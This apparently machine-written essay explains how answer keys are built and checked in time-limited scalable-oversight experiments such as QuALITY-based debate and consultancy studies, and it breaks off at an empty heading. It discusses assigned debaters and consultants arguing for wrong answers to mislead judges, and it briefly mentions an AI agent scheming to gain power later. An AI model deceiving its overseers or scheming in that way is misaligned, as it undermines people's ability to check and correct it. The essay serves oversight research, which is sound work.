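# Untimed human readers as the answer key in time-limited oversight experiments

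## Where the correct answers come from in a time-limited experiment

Oversight of an AI system means judging whether its output is correct or acceptable, so that people can train on it, use it or reject it. Time-limited oversight experiments measure how well people judge output they cannot check properly. A researcher gives a human judge a question, some help from an AI system (or from people standing in for one), and too little time to work out the answer alone. The researcher then scores the judge against answers from other people, the untimed readers, who had all the time they needed. The answers the researcher counts as correct make up the answer key, which papers in the field also call gold labels or ground truth.

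Such experiments are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people prefer. When the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, training rewards answers that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the wider problem, scalable oversight, as supplying reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance.

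Raters may be confident in their verdicts because a new procedure helped them or because a persuasive liar misled them. To tell which, somebody has to know the right answers, and if nobody can check a question, the experimenter can't know its answer any more than the raters can. Researchers therefore choose questions that are too hard for the raters but that somebody else can answer.

### One question from start to finish

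*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about Si Pond, a space pilot in a science-fiction story. The question asks what clearly showed Si's humility. The correct option is that he had no idea he would count as a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The wrong option is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The story includes a remark that Si would have preferred something more tangible than a gold watch, so a person who searches the text for "watch" will find a line that seems to fit the wrong option.

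The question comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions that test how well language models understand long texts. A typical QuALITY story is about 5,000 words long and, according to Bowman and colleagues, normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the debaters were freelance writers who had read the story. One argued for the Kudos Room and another for the banquet, each in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. A writer earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the option that writer had defended. Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. During those 90 seconds, they had the whole story on the screen next to the arguments and could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the text. They then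 had 30 seconds to settle on an answer.

The untimed readers had already answered the questions when Pang and colleagues built the collection. They read the whole story and answered all 20 of its questions, which took them about 50 to 60 minutes, and a majority vote determined the correct answer to each. To score the judge, the experimenter compares the judge's choice with the readers' answer. If the judge picked the Kudos Room, the judge was right. The judge's accuracy is the share of matches over many questions.

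The experimenters also needed the key before judging began, to assign the correct option to one writer and an incorrect one to another. A wrong entry in the key therefore puts the honest arguments on the side marked false and then penalises the judge for believing them.

### What the judge has to work with

Most of these experiments are designed to compare protocols, the fixed procedures by which a judge reaches a verdict. The simplest protocol is a chat. Bowman and colleagues let people freely question a language model that had access to the story before choosing one of four options.

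In debate, two debaters argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018, and it rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. If that holds, a debater who wants to win has reason to tell the truth, because an equally able opponent will expose anything else. The format varies between experiments. The writers who argued over Si Pond never saw each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, while the judge asked them questions and decided when to stop.

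Consultancy, the usual comparison, has a single adviser try to convince the judge of one answer. The experimenter assigns that adviser the wrong answer half of the time, which again requires an answer key. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which one person faces one expert who may be misleading them, with no opponent to object. A judge who believed every consultant would be right on half the questions, so any accuracy above 50 per cent has to come from the judge's own questioning and weighing of the evidence.

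### Sandwiching

The reading experiments are instances of a more general design. In the 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started with the language model GPT-3. It had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and remedies, but by default it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

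Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgments. With code, for example, expert software engineers would train a model to write short functions, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot program would then try to train a model to the same standard. They might use other models to explain technical terms, or split the problem into pieces small enough for them to judge. In another version, the more capable group is fluent in both English and French, while the less capable group knows only one of the languages and has a dictionary.

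The design is interesting only if the experts play no part in training the model. Cotra, replying to a commenter, agreed that neither the experts nor any data from them should enter the training process, and admitted that the post should have emphasized this more. Another commenter worried about the obvious shortcut of fine-tuning the model on a corpus of expert medical advice. That might well produce a good medical model, but it would not teach anyone how to supervise a model when no such corpus exists.

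Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental cycle with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model, changing their approach as they go, until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably. Experts take part only after this, when they review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this process with different oversight methods and ends with a judgement on whether any method of that type is good enough. If none is, the researchers also assess how often the methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. They want a method that non-experts can carry out correctly on the first attempt, without experts to catch their mistakes afterwards.

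### A stored key in place of the experts

Bowman and colleagues simplified the full cycle in two ways. First, their participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it. Second, the experimenters used what they call "Labels in Place of Experts". On a task such as multiple-choice question answering, the experimenter can score answers against an existing set of questions with known answers, and can therefore leave out the expert group. For QuALITY, the untimed readers take the experts' place, but they finished their work before the experiment began, so they never saw what the judge or the model did.

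Replacing experts with fixed labels saves a lot of work. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also replaced the human judges with language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and ran about five million model calls. No panel of experts could review that much output, but checking a chosen option against a stored one takes almost no effort.

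Bowman and colleagues note that without experts they cannot easily measure the best performance an expert could have got out of the model, so they do not know exactly how far short the non-experts fell. Using stored answers instead of experts also limits the experiment to questions with a single unambiguous answer. An expert reading the transcript might notice that the judge had reached the right option for a bad reason, or that the question made no sense, but a stored letter from A to D cannot reveal either problem.

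A stored key is also easy to leak to participants. Bowman and colleagues showed theirs the correct answer after every question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They acknowledge that this departs from sandwiching, since nobody will be able to reveal the answer when the uncertainty is real, but argue that the questions were too varied for the feedback to teach reusable knowledge of the subject matter. That seems fair, but the participants could still learn how far to trust the model, so anyone assessing such an experiment should find out how much practice with feedback the judges had.

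### Two ways of weakening the judge

Sandwiching requires people who are worse at the task than the model, and they can be hard to find for a reading test. An early commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested taking people who could do the task and either giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Researchers have since done both with QuALITY.

Some experiments allowed more than 90 seconds. Bowman and colleagues gave five minutes per question. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up to the 90-second experiment, used the same limit and based it on a pilot. In the pilot, three quarters of the best judges' responses took no more than 101 seconds after the first argument, and three quarters took no more than 195 seconds once the passage was open, which adds up to just under five minutes.

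A judge under a time limit still has the text, and can search it for a name that an adviser mentions and read the lines around it. This reasonably models an overseer who can check any given claim but doesn't have time to check them all. But people read at different speeds. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of their five QuALITY participants, apparently a gifted speed-reader, from the analysis because the design needs judges who lack something the model can supply. Parrish and colleagues concede that their time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

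The alternative is to hide the text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues the judge never sees the story, only the arguments and whatever short quotations the debaters choose to reveal. The software marks each quotation as genuine, so a debater can select misleadingly but cannot invent. With 250 characters of quotation per debater per round and stories averaging 27,700 characters, a round exposes at most about 1.8 per cent of the text. Enough rounds would expose all of it and remove the judge's handicap, so the experimenters charged for them. The judge's score was

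S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the answer marked correct in the key, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80 per cent on the correct answer scores about −0.42. Ending at 80 per cent on the wrong answer costs far more, about −2.42, while refusing to engage and saying fifty-fifty at the outset scores −1. The judge therefore does best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping once another round is unlikely to be worth its price.

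Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hide the story from the judge, using language models as debaters, three rounds and at most 900 words per transcript. They hide it because a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from their own knowledge, in which case the experiment measures nothing about debate. Kenton and colleagues object that this weakness is artificial. Future AI systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and results from a judge who merely lacks a document may not apply to one who could not follow the argument even with the document open. The objection also applies to time limits, since a hurried judge would understand the story if allowed to read it.

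These experiments all score answers to QuALITY questions against those of the same untimed readers, whether they weaken the judge by limiting time or by hiding the text. The selection of questions differs somewhat. For instance, Parrish and colleagues worked from a draft of the collection, while Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. But if those readers shared a misunderstanding of a story, the error would affect both kinds of experiment, and agreement between their results would not reveal it.

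### When no slower reader knows

These experiments work because the experimenter imposes a handicap on the judge that other people do not share. On a superhuman task, no human can supply a reliable answer, however much time is allowed. Khan and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass expert knowledge as they advance, leaving "no ground truth to rely on". Cotra had already raised the case of a model that picks stocks better than any human analyst. Cotra guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that methods that had worked in many sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of working a little beyond the level of the best humans. That may be right, but an experimenter who wanted to test it on the stock-picking model would have no expert to supply the correct answers.

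The difficulty can also arise with AI well short of superhuman ability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a reviewer who must decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, that is, behaving well for now in order to gain power later. Oversight protocols usually break a large problem into smaller ones and assume that one person can judge each piece correctly. Experts may disagree about a piece like this, and another hour or month might not lead them to agree. If they still disagree, the experimenter has no agreed answer to score the judge against.

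## Building an answer key from untimed readers

People who read a short story carefully usually agree about what happened in it. Pang and colleagues relied on that agreement to build QuALITY's answer key, but they also wanted questions that someone skimming the story would get wrong.

### Writing the questions

Pang and colleagues gathered 381 texts. Three quarters were stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and most of the rest were articles from the magazine *Slate*. They capped texts at 6,000 words, which cut the endings off about 40 per cent of the Gutenberg stories. Both the writers and the readers worked from these shortened versions.

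Twenty-two writers hired through Upwork, a freelancing platform, wrote the questions. Half of them had taught English or literature at school or college level. Two writers worked on each passage, and each wrote ten questions with four options and marked the correct answers, for a total of 7,620 questions.

A writer earned $12.50 per passage, plus a $1.20 bonus for some questions. The bonus required that most untimed readers choose the answer the writer had marked, that most of them call the question answerable and unambiguous, and that most time-limited readers get it wrong. Writers earned it on an average of 4.2 questions out of ten. The bonus encourages wrong options that look nearly right. If a writer takes this too far, the question has two defensible answers, and the untimed readers have to catch the flaw.

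### With and without a clock

The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Pang and colleagues paid 148 people to read a passage of about 3,000 words and answer ten questions about it, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass this entrance test, a candidate had to answer nearly all the clear questions correctly and recognise at least one of the ambiguous ones. The 45 people who passed formed a single pool for both the timed and untimed work.

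Five timed readers answered each question. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked before opening the passage. The passage then stayed on the screen for 40 seconds, and readers had five more seconds to choose an answer. A blank counted as wrong. Each set of ten questions included an easy one, such as who spoke a particular line, to check that readers were trying. A keyword search could find the answer at once. Timed readers got 83.8 per cent of the easy questions right and 48.2 per cent of the writers' questions.

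After answering each of a passage's 20 questions, the untimed readers also said whether the question was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the passage a person needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting, so each reader gave 80 responses per passage. Three people did this for each passage in the training set, which developers use to train models, and five for each passage in the development and test sets, which they use to evaluate them.

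### Counting the votes

The writer's label counts as one vote and each untimed reader's answer as another. An option enters the key only if it receives strictly more than half of all the votes, which means three out of four on a training question and four out of six on the others. Separately, more than half of the readers must call the question answerable and unambiguous. Here is how the rules work on imaginary questions for which the writer marked option A:

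| Readers' answers | Readers calling it answerable | Votes for the leading option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | 2 of 3 | A has 3 of 4 | Kept; the key is A |
| C, C, C | 3 of 3 | C has 3 of 4 | Kept; the key is C |
| A, C, C | 3 of 3 | A and C have 2 of 4 each | Dropped |
| A, A, A, B, C | 4 of 5 | A has 4 of 6 | Kept; the key is A |
| A, B, C, C, C | 5 of 5 | C has 3 of 6 | Dropped |
| A, A, A, A, A | 2 of 5 | A has 6 of 6 | Dropped |

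Of the 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4 per cent) passed. The notes Pang and colleagues published with the data also require more than half of the readers alone to match the key, but a strict majority of all the votes already guarantees this.

Overturning the writer's answer takes more readers than confirming it. With three readers, two are enough to confirm the answer, but all three are needed to overturn it. With five readers, confirming it takes three and overturning it takes four. The key differs from the writer's label on 274 questions, about 4 per cent of those written.

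### Three readers or five

More readers give better protection against careless mistakes. Suppose that each voter, including the writer, independently picks the right option 90 per cent of the time, and that all mistakes land on the same tempting wrong option. With three readers and the writer, the key is wrong when at least three of the four votes are wrong, which has probability

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037,

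or about four questions in a thousand. With five readers the figure drops to about one in a thousand. Fewer good questions end in a tie as well, 1.5 per cent instead of 4.9.

Adding readers to a majority vote makes the key worse on questions that lead most people to the same mistake. If each voter has a 70 per cent chance of picking the wrong option, three readers and a writer produce a wrong key 65 per cent of the time, and five readers and a writer do so 74 per cent of the time.

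Using five untimed readers instead of three also adds roughly $1.50 to the cost of each question, because each reader earned $14.63 per passage on average, or about 73 cents per question. Pang and colleagues put the cost of the whole procedure at $9.10 per question, including work on questions they later discarded, or about $61,000 for all the questions they kept. The writing cost $2.10 per question. Based on the rates of pay, the five timed answers cost about $1.80, and the untimed ones $2.20 with three readers or $3.70 with five. The rest presumably went to discarded questions, repeated readings and the marketplace's fees.

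Having fewer readers check the training questions makes sense in a test built for language models, because a wrong answer does more damage among the questions used to measure accuracy. But oversight researchers also score people on training questions, partly because Pang and colleagues never released the test set's answers. Michael and colleagues took 59 per cent of their questions from the training set, where only three readers had checked the writer's answer.

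### Asking whether the question has one answer

A vote can produce a key even when no option is clearly best. The instructions told readers who could not decide to pick whichever option was closest to correct. Suppose A and C are equally good, the writer marked A, and each of three readers picks A or C at random with equal probability. At least two of them will choose A half the time, and all three will choose C one time in eight. The vote alone would supply a "correct" answer to 62.5 per cent of such questions, or 69 per cent with five readers.

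The ambiguity rating is meant to remove these questions, but it works only if readers notice the problem and are willing to report it. Readers said there was a single best answer in 95.1 per cent of individual ratings on easier questions and 92.8 per cent on harder ones. These ratings may well be honest, since a writer earned the bonus only if most readers called the question answerable and unambiguous, but readers who ticked "yes" out of habit would have given nearly the same ratings.

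### Paying readers to match the majority

Untimed readers earned $6.50 per passage, plus 50 cents for each question where their answer and ambiguity rating both matched the majority. The bonus averaged $8.13, more than half of their total pay. Their instructions defined a correct response as one matching "the most common answer from other workers and the original writer".

Paying readers for agreement makes sense because someone on a flat fee can click through 80 responses in a few minutes, and until the key exists the researcher has little besides other readers' answers to check them against. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) uses the term "group output agreement" for the general scheme, in which a worker receives a bonus for giving the same answer as the majority of the other workers. In *What Will Others Choose?*, Rao, Huang and Fu (2013) tested a reward for matching the majority on a task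 of identifying locations and found that it led to consistently more accurate answers. Nothing in the QuALITY procedure showed readers one another's answers, so the obvious way to match other careful readers was to read carefully.

Paying for agreement goes wrong when a reader sees something that the others are likely to miss. Suppose one reader realises from a passing remark that the narrator has been lying, but expects the other two to believe the narrator. That reader can then expect to earn more by giving an answer they think is false. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reports a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that, at best, paying for agreement leads workers to report the answer that is correct according to the understanding they share. That is enough for most questions about a plot, but on hard questions an attentive reader is more likely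 to know something the others don't.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes how a crowd's errors don't cancel out when workers share a bias. For example, workers who have seen ten items with a true value of 100 tend to overestimate an eleventh whose value is 50. An extra reward for uncommon answers eliminated this bias in experiments on Mechanical Turk. This remedy seems hard to apply to multiple-choice questions about a story, where no option is common or uncommon before people start answering.

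I think the bonus does the most harm to the ambiguity rating.

 

A reader who alone calls a question ambiguous loses the 50-cent bonus even if their answer matches everyone else's. More than nine in ten ratings are "yes", so that is the safe response. In the first round, Pang and colleagues paid 40 cents per question and looked only at the answer. They changed both the amount and the criterion after reviewing the results and the workers' feedback. They also softened the penalty by counting everyone as correct when no answer had a majority. Someone building a new key could base the bonus only on matching answers and include a few deliberately ambiguous questions, as the entrance test did, to see who still notices them.

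### Replacing readers who disagree

Pang and colleagues applied two further checks. They automatically gave a passage to another reader and replaced the first reader's answers if the first reader disagreed with the writers' labels on at least 40 per cent of the questions (eight out of 20). They also dismissed any reader whose agreement with the key fell below 75 per cent in a round of data collection, discarded all of that reader's answers from the round, collected new ones and recalculated the key. They dismissed 11 people for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round.

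Both thresholds are lenient. Readers agreed with the key on 91.2 per cent of questions, so the average reader disagreed with it on fewer than two questions per passage. Someone who disagrees on eight has probably misunderstood the story or not read it.

The comparison with the writer also guards against a weakness of paying readers for agreement. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) points out that such payment schemes can have other stable outcomes that pay as well as honesty, or better. If every QuALITY reader always chose the longest option, they would all agree, outvote the writer and collect the full bonus without reading. But they would also disagree with the writers on a large share of the questions, which would trigger the replacement rule, unless the writers happened to make the correct option the longest.

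But the rule gives the writer more influence than one vote suggests. Suppose one of the two writers misunderstood a story and marked eight questions wrongly. A reader who understood it would disagree on exactly those eight, and the researchers would discard that reader's answers. The same would happen to the next good reader, while a reader who shared the writer's misunderstanding would pass. Pang and colleagues found ten passages that kept failing after several rounds of replacement, and suspected that a writer had misunderstood the passage. They stopped replacing readers for these passages and kept every set of answers.

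The four matching votes behind a typical training question are therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion from four unconnected people. One voter wrote the question. The other three passed the same entrance test, earned much of their pay by agreeing and risked losing the work if they disagreed too often. They also answered all 20 questions on the passage, so one misunderstanding of the plot could affect several votes. The pool was also small. Covering 381 passages with three or five readers each takes about 1,600 readings, or some 36 per person. Even the 91.2 per cent agreement is slightly too high, because it compares readers with a key their own votes helped decide. None of this shows that many of the answers are wrong. Testing that would require readers who took no part in the vote.

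### The hard subset

The hard subset is the questions in the final collection that most timed readers got wrong, according to the key. With five timed readers, a question qualifies if at most two of them chose the right option. The subset has 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the collection.

Five timed readers give only a rough measure of whether a question is hard. If 60 per cent of all timed readers would get a question right, a group of five will put it in the hard subset about 32 per cent of the time. The readers also improved with practice. Their accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last, so a question had to be harder in the last round to count as hard. A wrong answer key can also make a question look hard, because timed readers who find the true answer are marked wrong.

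Hard questions don't always require much reading. Untimed readers said that 81.3 per cent of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 73.9 per cent of the easier ones. The remaining hard questions needed only a sentence or two, if the reader could find the right passage, and an honest debater could settle them by quoting it. Michael and colleagues therefore removed questions that needed only a sentence or two, and Khan and colleagues set a minimum for the average context rating.

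### Requiring every reader to agree

Under the original rules, a training question can enter the hard subset even though one of its three untimed readers chose a different answer. This matters little when comparing language models over thousands of questions, but in a debate it may mean that the debater assigned the "wrong" answer has a reasonable case. Michael and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous or mistaken, their judges end up guessing what the question writer had in mind.

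Both teams therefore kept only hard questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the answer in the key. Khan and colleagues also required every reader to have called the question answerable and unambiguous, and the writer's label to match the key. For the experiments with human judges, they checked each question by hand and removed those that no longer made sense with two options, such as any with "all of the above" as an answer. Kenton and colleagues reused 400 of the filtered training questions and listed their high answerability as an advantage.

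Other researchers have selected questions differently. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, sampled from the hard subset and paired the correct option with the most tempting wrong one. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also started from the hard subset, but took at most one question per text and used whichever wrong option came next in the list. Parrish and colleagues required a wrong option that at least three of five timed readers had chosen or that more than half of the untimed readers had named as the best decoy. These experiments all use QuALITY, but their accuracy figures come from different selections of questions. Beyond QuALITY, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also required settled answers, choosing only debate topics that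 were objectively verifiable, with an identifiable ground truth.

Requiring unanimity gives some protection against shared mistakes, which adding voters to a majority vote does not. On the earlier question, where each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being misled, a wrong answer gets through 65 per cent of the time under the ordinary rule. If the writer and all three readers must agree, that falls to 24 per cent, and with five readers it falls to 12 per cent. The filter is therefore weaker on training questions, which have fewer readers, and anyone assessing an experiment should check how many readers had to agree.

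If voters are independent and each is right 90 per cent of the time, requiring all four to agree discards about a third of good questions, and requiring all six discards nearly half. Requiring agreement also removes disputed questions, which limits what the experiment can establish about cases where careful people disagree. Khan and colleagues also restricted themselves to science fiction and excluded any story that a judge had already seen in an earlier question, which left 200 usable questions for their human judges.

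## Checking how often the key is wrong

The key error rate is the share of questions on which the answer key is wrong. Researchers can't measure it from the votes used to set the key, so somebody else has to read the story. Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the QuALITY questions to new readers, and Michael and colleagues later asked people who had just debated a question whether they thought the key was right.

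### Asking new readers

Pang and colleagues picked 20 passages at random, with 367 questions between them, and had three people answer each question. None of the three had worked on that passage before, and their answers did not count towards the key. Their majority vote matched the key on 93.5 per cent of all the questions, 89.1 per cent of the hard subset and 97.0 per cent of the remaining, easier questions. These percentages work out to 24 disagreements, with 18 among the 165 hard questions and six among the 202 easier ones.

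With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of disagreement is about 4 to 10 per cent for all questions and 7 to 17 per cent for the hard ones. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a reader who misunderstands a story may get several of its questions wrong.

Pang and colleagues present the 93.5 per cent as an estimate of human accuracy, which assumes the key is correct. Someone who trusted the new readers instead could call it the accuracy of the key. The check measures only disagreement between the two. The 24 disagreements could all be the new readers' mistakes, or all be errors in the key. The key could also have had 40 errors, if the new readers made the same mistake as the key on another 16 questions and made no other mistakes. The 6.5 per cent disagreement rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the key's error rate. More readers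 of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not expose the mistakes they share with the key.

The new readers also marked 98.5 per cent of the questions as answerable and unambiguous, so most of the 24 disagreements must concern questions that seemed clear to them. Asking readers to report unclear questions would not have caught these disagreements.

### Why wrong keys gather in the hard subset

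The new readers disagreed with the key nearly four times as often on hard questions as on easier ones. Careful readers presumably make more mistakes on hard questions, which would explain part of the difference. But the hard subset probably also has a higher rate of wrong keys, since timed readers who find the true answer to a wrongly keyed question are marked wrong, which makes the question look hard.

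Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 per cent of all keys are wrong. Suppose also that most timed readers "miss" 90 per cent of the wrongly keyed questions and 48 per cent of the sound ones. Then the share of wrong keys among the hard questions is

P(wrong | hard) = (0.03 × 0.90) / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.48) = 0.027 / 0.4926 ≈ 0.055.

In a collection of 1,000 questions, 30 would have wrong keys, and 27 of those would be in the hard subset along with 466 questions with correct keys. About 5.5 per cent of the hard questions would then have wrong keys, against 0.6 per cent of the rest. Using only the hard questions would therefore nearly double the key error rate, from 3 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

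The result depends heavily on the assumption that timed readers miss 90 per cent of the wrongly keyed questions. That figure is plausible when the untimed readers made a careless mistake or misjudged a close call, since people skimming the text have no particular reason to pick the same wrong option. It is much less plausible when the story is misleading, because hurried readers would be misled too and would match the wrong key. If timed readers missed only 30 per cent of the wrongly keyed questions, 1.9 per cent of the keys in the hard subset would be wrong, a smaller share than in the whole collection.

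Michael and colleagues used only hard questions on which the untimed readers had all agreed, so their debaters' opinions show how many answers are doubtful despite that agreement.

### A debate experiment that also checked its key

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They all both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

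Every question had two options, the answer in the key and the wrong answer that untimed readers had most often named as the best decoy. The judge, who could not see the story, began by giving a probability for each option. In 91 per cent of debates these opening probabilities were between 45 and 55 per cent, so judges rarely favoured either answer by much at the start. Debaters then wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including quotations, and the judge updated the probabilities after each round. A consultant, arguing alone, could write twice as much, so judges had the same amount to read per round in both protocols. Debaters and consultants earned higher scores when the judge's final probability for their side was higher. The scores determined places on a leaderboard but did not affect pay.

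Judges matched the key in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the protocols were equally good. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

The experimenters also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as debater and consultant. Judges matched the key in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. They were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

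The comparison between the human protocols was not fully controlled. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the team did not develop consultancy until June, after some participants had changed. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, debate's advantage remained statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

### What the debaters thought of the key

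After each session the participants learned which answer the key marked as correct. The debaters, who had read the story, then rated whether that answer was correct on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), where 3 meant disputable, with equal support for both answers. They gave a 1 in 2 per cent of cases, a 2 in 1 per cent, a 3 in 10 per cent, and a 4 or 5 in the remaining 87 per cent.

Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the highest accuracy a judge could achieve. If a 4 or 5 means that the key is right, and a 3 means that it has an even chance of being right, the ceiling is

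87 + (10 × 0.5) = 92 per cent.

They report "about 92.5%". The extra half-point could come from rounding in the published shares, or from counting the 2s as even chances too. Either way, judges in debates scored 84%, about eight points below the ceiling.

Raters judged the key more likely wrong than right in only 3 per cent of their ratings. Most of the 7.5 per cent gap comes from disputed questions, where even a perfect judge would match the key only half the time, so 7.5 per cent is not the share of answers that are wrong.

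Still, the debaters called 13 per cent of the answers disputable or worse, even though every question had passed a unanimous vote of three or five careful readers. Arguing about a question for several rounds seems to expose problems that reading the story and picking an option does not. The debaters were not neutral, though, since one had just attacked the keyed answer and the other had defended it. Michael and colleagues also note that the true ceiling may be above 92.5 per cent, because participants could sometimes guess the intended answer even when they thought it was mistaken.

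The experimenters then reviewed every wrong verdict by hand and tagged its causes, allowing several tags for each. Among the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, they tagged 13 per cent of debates and 4 per cent of consultancies as "Bad Question", meaning that the question assumed something false or the keyed answer was plainly wrong. The published percentages fit three of 24 debates and one of 25 consultancies.

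Other causes were much more common. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38 per cent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25 per cent, the judge stopped after a single round. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

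The team tagged only verdicts scored as wrong, so the audit missed judges who matched a wrong key. These judges got full credit for a false belief about the story.

### Correcting a judge's score

A wrong key usually makes a good judge look worse. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which the judge picks the option that really is correct, and let e be the key error rate. On a question with two options, the judge scores a point if the judge and the key are both right. The judge also scores a point if both are wrong, because they must then have chosen the same option. If the judge and the key make their mistakes independently,

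observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Rearranging this gives the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.075, the 84 per cent for debate becomes 0.765 / 0.85, or 90 per cent, and the 74 per cent for consultancy becomes 0.665 / 0.85, or 78 per cent. Errors in the key move scores towards 50 per cent, so a perfect judge would score only 92.5 per cent, though someone tossing a coin would still score 50. Correcting for these errors therefore widens the gap between debate and consultancy from 10 points to about 12. This doesn't make the result more statistically significant, because the correction increases the random variation by the same factor.

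The formula does not apply to experiments with four options. When the key is wrong, a judge who also misses the true answer may choose a different wrong option, so the judge and the key match by accident less often.

The audit of wrong verdicts offers a rough test of the correction. If 7.5 per cent of the keys were wrong and judges were truly right 90 per cent of the time, then in about ten of the 154 debates the judge would have chosen the true answer and the experimenters would have marked it as a mistake. Michael and colleagues tagged three bad questions, two mistaken debates that hinged on slight differences in meaning, and one that required large guesses beyond the text. Even if these were all separate debates, they would total six, fewer than the expected ten.

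So 7.5 per cent is probably too high for this purpose, or the errors are not independent. If the error rate is instead 3 per cent, the share of ratings in which the key was marked wrong, the corrected accuracies are 86 per cent for debate and 76 per cent for consultancy. The formula then predicts about four debates in which the judge was right and the key was wrong, which is much closer to the audit. The lower rate also seems better in principle, because an evenly disputed question has no true answer for the judge to find.

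### When the judge and the key share a mistake

Independence is a strong assumption here because the judge, the debaters and the untimed readers are all people reading the same kind of fiction. Michael and colleagues also told their judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked, which rewards matching the key even where it is wrong.

To see how much this matters, let m be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the judge picks the key's wrong answer. The judge gets undeserved credit on those questions, and undeserved blame on the other wrongly keyed ones. Taking away the credit and cancelling the blame gives

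true accuracy = observed accuracy + e(1 − 2m).

If the judge's errors are independent of the key's, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time follows a wrong key only 10 per cent of the time, and with e = 0.075 the formula again corrects an observed score of 84 per cent to 90. If the judge follows the wrong key half the time, the errors cancel out and the true accuracy is also 84 per cent. If the judge always follows it, the true accuracy is 76.5 per cent. An observed score of 84 per cent could therefore come from a judge whose true accuracy is six points higher or 7.5 points lower.

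A noisy key is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether judges are accurate enough to rely on than for someone who wants to know which protocol is better. With 7.5 per cent of keys wrong in both protocols, key errors alone could explain debate's whole 10-point advantage only if judges agreed with wrong keys 67 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies, for instance 80 per cent of the time against 13. A gap that large is hard to believe.

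### When a language model disagrees with the key

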